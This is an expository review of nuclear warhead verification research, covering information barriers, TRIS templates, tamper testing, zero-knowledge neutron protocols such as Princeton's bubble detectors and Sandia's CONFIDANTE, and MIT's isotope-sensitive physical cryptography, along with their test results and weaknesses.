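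In December 2010 Norway played the inspector on a familiarisation visit to a British nuclear weapons site. Such visits are meant to teach inspectors about the building, the weapon container and how well their equipment will work, but the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the container was made. They could not judge whether their seals and detector would be effective or whether the host could fool the measurement, and they left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

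In 2012 the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, using samples of hundreds of grams, and then improved the software. By 2015 the barrier could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade. The two governments still called it a research tool and said that several factors would make it difficult to use in practice.

### TRIS and the stored template

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, chose template checks instead. Its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) records the gamma spectrum of an accepted item and compares the spectra of later items with it (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001).

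The template is secret and has to be stored between inspections, whereas AVNG's thresholds were public and the UK–Norway barrier deleted its measurements. The host won't let the inspector read the template, and the inspector worries that the host will replace it. A later version of TRIS therefore adds a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. The signature can show that the template has not changed, but not that it was made from a real warhead. One proposal is to run an attribute check on the original item first, which would at least rule out the crudest dummies.

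Sandia has been fixing weaknesses in TRIS for more than two decades. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that in the original design the component that sorted gamma rays by energy was outside the protected enclosure, and that a programmable chip inside held data that software checks did not cover. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version. Its "red" side handles all the secret information, and its "black" side lets only harmless messages through.

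### Who handles the device last

Whoever handles the device last before the measurement could alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the New START procedure for equipment supplied by the inspector. The inspector sent it 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. The host also stored it between uses. That equipment was only a simple neutron counter. A device that analyses secret spectra would justify much longer examinations, giving the host more opportunities to tamper with it.

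The Trilateral Initiative had the same problem. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the United States or Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods. They might then reject it without giving a reason, and might not return it. If they accepted it, the agency would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The parties agreed that all three should design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could try this in full.

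MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose that the two sides design the system together and that the host certify several copies. The inspector then chooses one copy at random to measure the warhead and takes at least one other home to take apart. The copy that measures the warhead never has to leave the host's site.

An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose the host supplies ten copies and rigs five, and the inspector uses one and dismantles another. The host succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an honest one, and the chance of that is 28%. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host does best to rig only two, and its chance of success falls to 13%. It also has a 53% chance of getting caught at each inspection, and about a 98% chance of getting caught at least once in five inspections.

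These figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy always reveals the tampering, and that nobody touches the chosen copies after the draw. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues find the second assumption especially awkward. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, they warn that random selection changes the authentication problem rather than solving it. The inspector gains time and access to study a copy, but must also be sure that neither copy has changed since the draw, even though one may be a large machine deep inside the host's country. Smaller modules are easier to ship home, though very small ones are easier to lose track of.

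Random selection also can't protect against a flaw that every copy shares, such as a hidden function in a commercial chip. This is the main argument for very simple hardware. Vavrek and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2019 paper in which Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed measuring warheads with vintage electronics. The designers of a 1970s processor are unlikely to have planned a back door for a future warhead inspection, and the chip has few enough parts for an inspector to examine. It also has far too little memory for a large neural network.

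Both sides also need to see the software. Vavrek and colleagues recommend giving the inspector the source code, the finished program and the compiler that translates one into the other. Even that would not be enough, because a doctored compiler can insert instructions that aren't in the source code. Britain and Norway wrote their barrier's software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler, while assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the instructions the processor runs.

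Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all, as in the zero-knowledge checks that the next section covers.

### A tamper test with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues also tried differential fuzz testing, a way to detect tampering without taking the device apart ("fuzz" is programmers' term for random input). Before handing the device to the host, the inspector runs it through a secret, random series of settings and records the results. When the host returns it, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences. This checks the detector, electronics and software together, whereas comparing the source code with an approved copy would miss a change to a software library that the code relies on.

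The researchers used a sodium iodide gamma detector, an ordinary small computer and a weak caesium source. Each series had 100 measurements, and those in the first test lasted 30 seconds each. To compare two spectra, they squared the difference between the counts in each of 1,024 energy channels, divided it by the sum of the two counts, and averaged the results across the channels. Random variation alone gives an average of about 1, and a much higher figure suggests tampering.

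They tried two kinds of sabotage. In the first, to make up for missing weapon material, hidden software added 10% to the counts between two and three o'clock, when the host expected the inspection. The random settings included the computer's clock, so about a third of the measurements ran with it set to a false time within that hour. Of the 100 measurements, 38 set off the alarm, compared with none on the untouched system.

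The second sabotage pushed the total count towards the expected figure whenever it was too high or too low. Random changes to the detector's settings also altered the count, so the hidden software adjusted genuine measurements too, which revealed the sabotage in 70 of the 100. The researchers had to raise the alarm threshold from 2 to 4 for this test, probably because the detector's response had drifted between runs. Even so, the untouched system raised one false alarm, perhaps caused by switching on the detector.

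These attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated one could go unnoticed. If the hidden software activated only when it detected plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, tests with caesium would never trigger it. Inspectors might then have to test with weapon materials, which are much harder to bring to an inspection.

Fuzz testing is also much less useful for a finished information barrier. The experiment compared full spectra, but a barrier shows only one to six yes-or-no answers, and a 10% change in the counts may not change any of them. Designers also give warhead barriers few settings to vary, for security reasons.

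Vavrek and colleagues suggest that machine learning might detect tampering better than their formula, but think the formula may be easier to negotiate into a treaty. This seems right, because diplomats can write the formula and an alarm threshold into an annex, and either side can check the result with a spreadsheet.

### Whether a gamma signature is unique

A device that works as intended can still pass a fake if the fake gives off the same radiation as a warhead. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) used computer models of several warheads and possible hoaxes to simulate how TRIS and two Princeton University barriers, IBX and IBX II, would respond. They found that many of the gamma signatures were not unique and that a host might be able to imitate them.

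This was a simulation study, so it does not show that anyone has built a convincing hoax or that one would fool a physical device. But it does undermine the assumption that a matching gamma spectrum is enough to identify a warhead. Lucke, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2026) write in *Mimicking Nuclear Warhead Signatures via Shielding of Radioactive Material* that ensuring signatures are unique remains a challenge.

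Their 2024 study also found that systems that divide the spectrum into only a few broad energy bands, or bins, had trouble with warheads of different ages. As plutonium ages, some of it turns into americium, which emits gamma rays of its own. Designers use few bins to keep a device simple and limit how much of the host's secret information it records.

Neither duplicate devices nor fuzz testing would catch such a hoax, because nobody has tampered with the equipment. The inspector needs a different kind of evidence, such as a neutron measurement or proof that the item came off a deployed missile. Better software would not help if the two objects emit the same gamma rays. A neural network might help if the spectra differed slightly but the device's few broad bins hid the difference, though the device would then have to record the host's secret in finer detail.

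## Zero-knowledge warhead checks: the Princeton neutron protocol and Sandia's CONFIDANTE

An information barrier has to record the host's secret before it can hide it. In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed an inspection whose results would contain no secret to hide. Their paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, adapted an idea that cryptographers had developed in the 1980s.

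### The cave

*Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification* (Krentz-Wee, 2020) explains zero-knowledge proofs with the example of a cave. The cave has two entrances, each leading to a passage, and a locked door deep inside separates the passages. Alice claims to know the password to the door. Bob wants proof, but she won't tell him the password.

Alice walks in by either entrance while Bob looks away. Bob then picks an entrance at random and tells her to come out there. If she knows the password, she can always do it, going through the door if necessary, without revealing the password to Bob. If she doesn't know it, she can do it only when Bob happens to pick the entrance she used, so she has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds and about a one in a million chance of getting through 20.

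In a zero-knowledge proof, an honest Alice should pass, a bluffing Alice should almost never pass, and Bob should learn nothing except whether her claim is true. In a warhead inspection, the first two requirements mean few false alarms and few missed hoaxes.

A film of the cave would convince nobody else, because Alice and Bob could have agreed on the exits beforehand. Cryptographers want that limitation, but in warhead inspections other governments may want evidence that the host and the inspector are not faking the result together, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. Their report came from a panel of weapons laboratory staff who spent a day looking for problems with the Princeton proposal.

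### From marbles to neutrons

The 2012 design relied on a hypothetical detector that kept only a few digits of its count. The version the three researchers published in *Nature* in June 2014 needs only addition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes their claim that sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

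A companion paper in INMM's 2014 workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, explains the method with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100. She wants to prove that the numbers match without revealing them. She privately puts enough marbles in each of two buckets to reach 100 once a cup is added. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts. If both buckets contain 100 marbles, he has evidence that the cups matched, but does not know how many marbles were in them.

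For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles and bubble detectors replace the buckets. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing droplets of liquid ready to boil. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can expand into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the tube stores its count without any electronics that either side could rig. Gamma rays do not affect the detector.

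An inspection compares a reference warhead with another item that the host says is identical:

1. The two sides agree on a total number of bubbles. It equals the number a detector would collect with nothing between it and the neutron source.
2. In private, the host measures how many bubbles each detector collects behind a warhead of this type. It then takes fresh detectors and exposes each one directly to the source for just long enough to supply the rest of the total. This starting count is the preload.
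3. The inspector chooses the angle at which to examine the items. The host brings out two covered sets of detectors preloaded for that angle, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which item.
4. The host sends a beam of neutrons through each item. Both sides measure the output of the source with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. The round passes if every detector is close enough to the agreed total.

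Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a detector collects 400 bubbles behind the reference warhead. The host preloads it with the missing 600. A genuine item adds about 400, bringing the total to about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. If a hoax blocks more neutrons and adds only 300, the detector reads 900, which is more than three standard deviations low. A genuine item would produce a reading that low by chance less than once in a thousand measurements.

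The preload has to vary at random too. Radiation counts have a variance equal to their average, so a count of 400 varies by about 20, the square root of 400. If the preload were exactly 600 every time, the total would also vary by only 20. After many rounds, an inspector could square that figure and recover the secret count of 400. But the host makes the preload with neutrons, so it varies by about 24 around 600. Variances add, so the total has a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. A detector with a secret count of 700 and a preload of 300 gives the same average and variation, both of which the inspector could have predicted before the inspection started.

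### How a host might cheat

A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to suit the hoax, with a preload of 700 instead of 600. But it has to hand over both sets before the inspector assigns them. Half the time, the inspector will put the wrong set behind each item, and the detectors will read 900 for the hoax and 1,100 for the reference. If the counts always expose such a mismatch, the host has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of passing *n* rounds, or about 3% for five rounds. If one mismatch in ten goes undetected, the chance of passing five rounds rises to about 5%.

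A more cautious host might preload both sets with 650. The reference would then read 1,050 and the hoax 950, each about 1.6 standard deviations from the expected 1,000. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, both would pass most rounds, however the inspector assigned the detectors. The inspector can catch this by adding up the rounds. After ten, the hoax's counts should total 10,000, give or take 100, but they total about 9,500.

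Inspectors can also test many items together. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate a cheating host's odds with ten items, one of them the reference. If five are hoaxes, the host needs the inspector to match all five hoax preloads to the hoaxes by luck, a 1 in 252 chance. The host does best by replacing either one item or all nine. Either way, only one item differs from the rest, so the chance of a lucky match is 1 in 10. Allowing for a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. Philippe and colleagues think this may be enough to deter cheating, and a second round would cut the host's chance of escape to about 4%.

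A failed round also reveals something about the host's warhead, because the preload no longer cancels out. This gives the host another reason to be honest, but an honest mistake can reveal the same information.

### Simulated tungsten and real steel

The 2014 work used computer simulations of a non-nuclear test object with about eight kilograms of tungsten in rings. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) shows cases in which a host replaces the tungsten rings with lead or removes 543 grams of tungsten from one part of the outer ring.

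Large changes were easy to detect, with a total of as few as 1,000 bubbles per detector needed, according to INMM's companion paper. But if the host replaced only the 543 grams, about 7% of the tungsten, with lead, inspectors might need a total of 32,000 to catch it 95% of the time. The difference is small because lead blocks a good share of the neutrons that the tungsten would have blocked. A larger total makes a small difference easier to detect by reducing random variation, from about 3% at 1,000 bubbles to about 0.6% at 32,000.

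Philippe and colleagues tried the method on real objects in 2016. They built a reference item from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, hid it under an aluminium hood, and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. The neutrons had an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV), high enough to penetrate dense metal. Each exposure lasted about four minutes. The researchers aimed for only about 120 bubbles per exposure, because bubbles in a crowded tube hide one another from the camera. They repeated each test ten times and added the results, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles.

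The researchers tested a matching item and four hoaxes. For each of the seven detectors, they squared the difference between its reading and the agreed total, then divided by the expected variance. The sum of the seven results is a mismatch score, which should be around 7 for a genuine item.

| Item under the hood | Mismatch score | Chance of a genuine item scoring this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
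| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Under 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Under 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

Parties willing to accept false alarms on 5% of genuine items would have caught the last hoax, but a 1% limit would have let it pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or tightening the criterion when a result is this close.

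The experiment also exposed a way for information to leak. The host measures the reference before making the preloads, and that measurement has random error. If it gives 410 instead of 400, every preload is ten too low and genuine items will average 990 instead of 1,000. This shortfall would not be apparent from one inspection but might be after hundreds. The host can reduce the error by measuring the reference for longer.

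This experiment was good evidence that the arithmetic works with real neutrons and imperfect detectors, but it was a much weaker test of the whole inspection. The objects contained no uranium or plutonium, and the researchers used only one angle and one neutron energy. They also preloaded the detectors for the reference every time, so they didn't test a host who cheats by preparing a special set of detectors for the hoax.

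### CONFIDANTE's rotating mask

Physicists at Sandia, the weapons laboratory that developed TRIS, liked the inspector's last-minute choice but disliked the preloads. A preloaded detector contains the host's secret in reverse, so the inspector cannot examine it before the measurement, and the host has to prepare it and run the measurement out of the inspector's reach. In *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System*, Marleau and Brubaker add that each measurement uses up the preload, so the two sides cannot keep it under seal as they could a stored template.

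Their alternative, CONFIDANTE, compares two items directly. A single neutron detector stands between them, inside a rotating plastic mask full of openings. The mask is antisymmetric, so wherever one half has an opening, the opposite point on the other half is solid.

In a simplified version, the mask has one open half and one solid half, and two identical items sit on opposite sides of the detector. An item sends 100 neutrons a second to the detector when it is behind the open half and 40 when it is behind the solid half. One item is always behind each half, so the total stays at 140 as the mask turns. If one item emits a fifth fewer neutrons, it contributes 80 or 32, and the total switches between 120 and 132. A real mask has a finer pattern, which makes the count sensitive to the items' shape as well as their strength. A steady count means the items match, and nobody has to load secret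 data into the machine to check.

Sandia first tested this at Livermore with two identical hemispheres of plutonium oxide. Marleau and Krentz-Wee report in *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* that the matching pair gave an average of 19.2 counts per degree of rotation with a variance of 19.6, almost exactly what random variation would produce. When they turned one hemisphere by 90 degrees, the average rose to 30.0 and the variance to 39.7. Identical objects would produce counts this uneven only about seven times in a million.

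A second prototype has a 3D-printed spherical mask. Krentz-Wee found that it could distinguish sources whose diameters differed by more than five centimetres. That is fairly coarse, since the plutonium ball in one of Princeton's simulations was eight centimetres across.

Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller rehearsal in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. Marleau (2025) gives the details in the final summary report on COGNIZANT, a gamma-ray version of CONFIDANTE. The researchers moved two equally strong neutron sources in circles to imitate rings. In the true-positive tests, both rings had the same radius of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres. In the true-negative tests, one ring's radius was two centimetres larger than the other's. A simple counter set off an alarm if the count at any mask position fell outside agreed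 limits.

Over twenty trials, the alarm rates for mismatched rings agreed with the model's predictions within the uncertainties. In a conference paper of the same title, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2024) had reported agreement for the matching rings as well. They judge the alarm rates high enough to encourage compliance, which is a weaker claim than saying the method would catch every hoax. The rings differed by only four centimetres in diameter, which made this a fairly demanding test of shape, but it was an easier test of materials because both sources were of the same kind.

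In the rehearsed procedure, inspectors can open the machine beforehand, inspect the mask and electronics, and check the detector with a source kept in joint custody. During the comparison, however, they see only whether an alarm has gone off, not the counts. This amounts to a small information barrier, although Sandia had originally presented full access to the data as CONFIDANTE's main advantage. A counter with two limits is still far easier to examine than a computer. The host also chooses the mask positions, so a dishonest host could pick those at which its hoax differs least from the reference. Letting the inspectors choose would seem safer.

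In August 2025 the team took CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT to Pantex and measured two assemblies that contained the nuclear part of a weapon without the high explosive or electrical components. Marleau reports that the systems confirmed a match and rejected a mismatch using neutrons and two ranges of gamma-ray energy. The match may have involved only one assembly, because the plan allowed the team to combine two measurements of the same assembly, shifted by half a turn, if no identical pair was available. That would test the equipment but not how it handles the small differences between two real warheads of the same type.

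### The first genuine warhead

Both methods are template checks, so they need a genuine reference and have the same initialisation problem that Britain and Norway met. The Princeton researchers use the usual remedy of taking the reference, or "golden", warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks.

The host might have put a dummy on that missile in advance, so the Sandia panel suggested choosing several warheads from different missiles and checking that they match one another. If a tenth of the missiles carried dummies and the inspector picked five at random, the chance that all five were dummies would be 1 in 100,000. To have an even chance of passing off five dummies, the host would need to put them on about 87% of its missiles, which would largely disarm it.

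This argument is strong for warhead types that are still deployed, but it does not help with a retired type like the W84, which is no longer on any missile, or with bombs that the host keeps in storage. Inspectors would need other evidence for those, such as production records or an attribute check. A neural network could replace the template, as Chinese researchers proposed in 2025, but someone would still have to vouch for the examples used to train it.

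In the Princeton protocol, the golden warhead must also be present at every later inspection, with an unbroken chain of custody. CONFIDANTE is a little more flexible, because an item that has matched the golden warhead can serve as the reference for the next one, provided that inspectors keep track of it. Marleau notes that the comparisons could begin before anyone has authenticated a warhead. If one of the linked items later matches a golden warhead, the rest gain credibility too.

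### Measurement time

The 2016 experiment needed about 40 minutes of exposure to reach 1,191 bubbles per detector. With the same source and detectors, reaching 32,000 would take about 18 hours. Five rounds for each of 100 warheads would take about a year of continuous exposure. Marleau and colleagues doubted in 2015 that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object.

Several detector sets could work in parallel, at greater cost. Sandia set a limit of one hour per comparison for COGNIZANT. A larger detector counts faster but also blurs the mask's pattern. In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, Goldston, Gläser and colleagues propose replacing the bubble detectors with a screen that glows when neutrons hit it. A mirror would combine the item's image with a printed complement, and a camera would record only the sum. This should be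 faster and more precise, but the host would again have to keep the complement secret, and the camera would reintroduce electronics. Another version would eliminate the complement by sending neutron beams through a golden warhead and a second item on opposite sides of a CONFIDANTE mask.

### Misalignment and other accidents

If an honest host places a warhead slightly to one side, its image no longer cancels the preload. Some detectors next to an edge read too high and others too low, revealing part of the outline. The wrong dose of neutrons causes a similar problem, and if the source never switches on, the inspector sees the whole preload.

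Smaller errors can leak information gradually. An inspector who kept the results of hundreds of inspections could average away the random variation and find the underlying pattern. Machine learning would probably help, because it is good at combining many faint signals. So unless the match is perfect and leaves nothing to recover, a host would have to consider what future software might find in the saved results, as well as what an inspector can see on the day.

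Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host check the results first. Someone would photograph the detectors without developing the film, the host would look for leaks in private, and the inspector would later compare the released detectors with the photographs. The film stops the host from altering the result, but the host could still refuse to release the detectors. If it can cancel every failed round as an accident, it can keep trying until a hoax passes by chance, and the 1 in 2^*n* guarantee no longer holds. A treaty would need a strict limit on cancellations.

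The Sandia panel's simpler idea was to shuffle the detectors before reading their counts. The inspector could still see that one detector's count was far from the agreed total, but not where that detector had been. The panel was unsure whether the spread of the counts alone might reveal something.

CONFIDANTE also has to be aligned. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* quotes Marleau as saying that "a slight misalignment could reveal outlines". One safeguard is to reduce the data to a single number that measures how random the count looks, since nobody could reconstruct an image from that number. The alarm limits in the 2025 procedure serve the same purpose. They also help with another leak Marleau identified, in which the edges of the mask openings cause slight fluctuations even when the items match.

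### Telling isotopes apart

A beam of 14 MeV neutrons reveals shape and density well, but isotopes of the same element block it to a similar degree. A host might therefore keep its weapons-grade material and submit a copy made from a less valuable isotopic mix.

The Princeton group's first answer was to put more detectors to the side of the item, where they would pick up neutrons from fission rather than from the beam. INMM's companion paper estimates that replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 would roughly halve the fission that the beam causes. Replacing weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade would change the amount of fission very little. But reactor-grade plutonium emits many more neutrons on its own, so inspectors could detect that swap with the side detectors while the neutron source is off.

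The other answer is to use slower neutrons. Glaser and Goldston simulated a beam of about 0.3 MeV and detectors that respond only above 0.5 MeV. The beam's neutrons are too slow to produce bubbles, so the bubbles come from the faster neutrons released by fission, and the number of bubbles depends on the isotopes. The simulation compared plutonium balls with 93.7% and 81.2% plutonium-239, at an agreed total of 10,000 bubbles. Both answers still need to be tested on real weapon materials, since the 2016 test used only steel and aluminium.

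CONFIDANTE's neutron version has a different weakness, because it has no beam and relies on neutrons that the items themselves emit, mostly from plutonium-240. It reveals little about uranium, and a carefully arranged substitute source could in principle imitate the plutonium. COGNIZANT should make such imitation harder, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at different energies. To test directly which isotopes a warhead contains, researchers at MIT turned to beams tuned to energies that particular isotopes absorb.

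## Isotope-sensitive checks with physical encryption: the MIT experiments

A host could use fairly cheap materials to make a copy with the right shape but the wrong isotopes. Depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, has almost the same density as weapons-grade uranium, and workers can machine it into the same shape. Reactor-grade plutonium, which is about 60% plutonium-239, could stand in for weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 90% plutonium-239.

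Measuring the radiation an item emits on its own may not be enough to expose such a copy, especially for uranium. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* that highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons and absorbs many of its own low-energy gamma rays. The MIT researchers therefore send a beam through the item and look for the energies missing on the other side.

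### Two ways to single out an isotope

An isotope's nuclei absorb radiation especially strongly at certain energies, called resonances. Uranium-238, for example, has a resonance at 2.176 MeV. In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a high-energy X-ray at one of these energies and then emits another X-ray. An isotope's resonances are usually more than 10 keV apart, and a good germanium detector can separate energies about 1 keV apart, so a specialist can usually tell which isotope produced a peak in the energy spectrum.

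The other method uses neutrons of roughly 1 to 10 electronvolts, about a million times less energetic than those in Princeton's main beam. Plutonium isotopes that are hard to tell apart with fast neutrons absorb these slower ones very differently. The source emits neutrons in short pulses, and the detector times their arrival. A neutron that takes twice as long to cover the same distance has a quarter of the energy, so the arrival times give an energy spectrum, with dips at the energies where particular isotopes have removed neutrons.

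### Adding a secret to the measurement

Either spectrum would reveal design secrets, so the host adds material of secret composition to the beam path. The fluorescence method uses a foil behind the warhead, and the detectors record only radiation from the foil. The neutron method uses a filter in line with the item. The inspector measures the template, then replaces it with the candidate and measures again with the same foil or filter. Both sides have to guard the secret material between measurements so that the host cannot change its thickness to make up for metal missing from a hoax.

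For neutrons of one energy passing through one material, the arithmetic is simple:

*T* = e^(−*μ*(*D* + *X*))

*T* is the fraction of neutrons that get through, *D* is the thickness of plutonium in the item, *X* is the thickness in the filter, and *μ* is how strongly each centimetre absorbs neutrons at that energy. The inspector can calculate *D* + *X* from *T*, but not *D* or *X* separately. A total of seven centimetres could be one in the item and six in the filter, or three and four. Since *X* is the same in both measurements, equal readings mean that the template and the candidate have equal *D*.

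In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) try this on a published estimate of a Soviet warhead's pit, its hollow plutonium core. The beam crosses 0.86 centimetres of plutonium in the pit and 6 centimetres in the filter. An inspector who correctly infers the total of 6.86 centimetres, and otherwise knows only that the pit fits in a 20-centimetre box, can conclude that the pit weighs between 0 and 45 kilograms. The inspector learns nothing useful from this range, since a bare plutonium sphere of about 10 kilograms would already sustain a chain reaction.

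In the fluorescence method, the foil's signal at one peak is roughly e^(−*μD*) multiplied by a factor that grows with the foil's thickness. A weak peak could therefore come from a thick warhead or a thin foil.

### What the inspector could still work out

A fluorescence spectrum has several peaks, though, and each gives the inspector another equation with the same unknown thicknesses. Collins (2018), in *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification*, simulated an inspector who combined these equations. With a 2.6 MeV beam, a single measurement was almost always enough to estimate the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 per unit area with an error below 100%. That estimate is rough, but it still reveals information the encryption is meant to hide. Lowering the beam energy to 2.16 MeV made the plutonium estimates much worse. Another remedy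 is to put plates of warhead material, again of secret thickness, in front of the warhead, so that even a perfect calculation would give only the combined amount in the warhead and plates.

Repeated measurements with the same filter can reveal how the item's thickness varies. If the inspector turns the item and the total rises from 6.86 to 7.10 centimetres, the inspector still doesn't know *D* but learns that the item is 0.24 centimetres thicker from the new angle. Engel and Danagoulian's solution is to use a new filter for every angle, so that each new equation contains a new unknown.

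The MIT researchers suggest stacking thin disks to make filters of any thickness from zero to 6 centimetres. But a very thin filter hides very little. A spherical pit is equally thick through its centre from every angle, so the lowest reading in a long series puts an upper limit on that thickness. If the host picked filter thicknesses evenly at random, the thinnest in 100 readings would typically be about 0.06 centimetres, and the inspector would learn that the pit, which is 0.86 centimetres thick, was at most about 0.92. The host would need to set a minimum filter thickness and keep that secret too.

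Using a single detector, which produces no picture, gives a warhead's design only limited protection. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, present a method for reconstructing an object from a limited number of noisy single-detector readings. They concentrate on symmetrical objects and leave out the encrypting foil, so they have not broken the MIT scheme. Still, a host would want a treaty to limit the number of readings.

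The spectrum can also reveal which elements are present, since gallium or an unexpected metal will produce dips if it absorbs neutrons in the measured range. To hide these elements, the host could put all of them in the filter, or add a spinning shutter that blocks neutrons outside the agreed energies. Engel and Danagoulian aim to protect most of the useful information, which is a lower standard than Princeton's, and they do not call their method a zero-knowledge proof.

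### Fluorescence: the 2016 proposal and the 2018 test

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed the fluorescence method and tested it in simulation on a model warhead based on the Black Sea measurements. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard hoaxes with a probability above 99.9%. According to slides by Danagoulian, who co-led the project, replacing the weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest signal by 107 standard deviations, and replacing it with a lower grade of plutonium changed it by 14.6.

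Kemp called the method the "first unspoofable warhead verification system" in a tweet that the Federation of American Scientists quoted. That goes too far. Kemp's co-author Macdonald acknowledges in the thesis *A framework for comparing nuclear warhead authentication protocols* that nobody can calculate a method's true rate of missed hoaxes without knowing every possible hoax.

In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) then tested the method on real objects. Their mock warhead was about 3 millimetres of depleted uranium between two slabs of plastic, which stood in for explosive. For the hoax, they replaced the uranium with lead and matched the mass per unit area to within 1%. They also tested objects with twice as much metal, including a hoax that kept half the uranium.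 Measuring each object took about an hour.

With the alarm set at three standard deviations, the three all-lead hoaxes scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and the half-lead one scored 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine object scored 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed overnight. The method therefore caught every hoax and raised no false alarm, though only one comparison tested for false alarms. Replacing uranium with lead changes the element as well as the isotope, so the experiment did not test a swap of isotopes alone, which the method is best suited to catching. The researchers also did not test changes of shape, and they left out the optional plates because these would have weakened the beam.

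A real warhead would also be much harder to measure. Published models put 50 to 200 grams of material per square centimetre in the beam's path, compared with 11 and 17 for the test objects, and the useful peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. With the 2018 equipment, measuring one would take several orders of magnitude longer. The researchers propose a dedicated facility, costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors. They estimate that it could catch a lead hoax in 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one of the thicker uranium models, and in about five hours for the hardest plutonium model.

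### Neutrons: the 2019 experiment

The neutron method started as an imaging system. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) simulated a mask that complements the pit's shape, so every neutron crosses the same total thickness and the image looks like that of a flat plate. In the simulation, about 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish reactor-grade from weapons-grade plutonium at five standard deviations.

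Engel and Danagoulian used a single detector instead of forming an image, and a plain filter instead of the mask. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder 3 centimetres long, nine-tenths molybdenum and one-tenth tungsten. They measured each object for about five minutes with neutrons from a large accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State.

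| Candidate | Chance of a genuine item differing this much: end-on | Turned 45° | Turned 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cylinder | 94% | 98% | 58% |
| Box with the same thickness end-on | 42% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Cylinder with half tungsten | Under 1% | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cylinder with nine-tenths tungsten | Under 1% | Not needed | Not needed |

The box passed end-on, as the researchers intended, but failed when they turned it. Turning an item would not distinguish between two hollow spheres with walls of the same thickness but different radii, because they give the same reading from every angle if the beam always passes through the centre. Inspectors would therefore also have to shift the item sideways at random.

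The biggest practical drawback is that conventional explosive stops slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in a Soviet warhead would weaken the beam by a factor of about 1,000. They therefore assume that the host has already removed the pit, behind a curtain in a room that inspectors have searched. So the method checks a warhead's plutonium after dismantlement has begun, and inspectors need a chain of custody to show that the pit came from the warhead.

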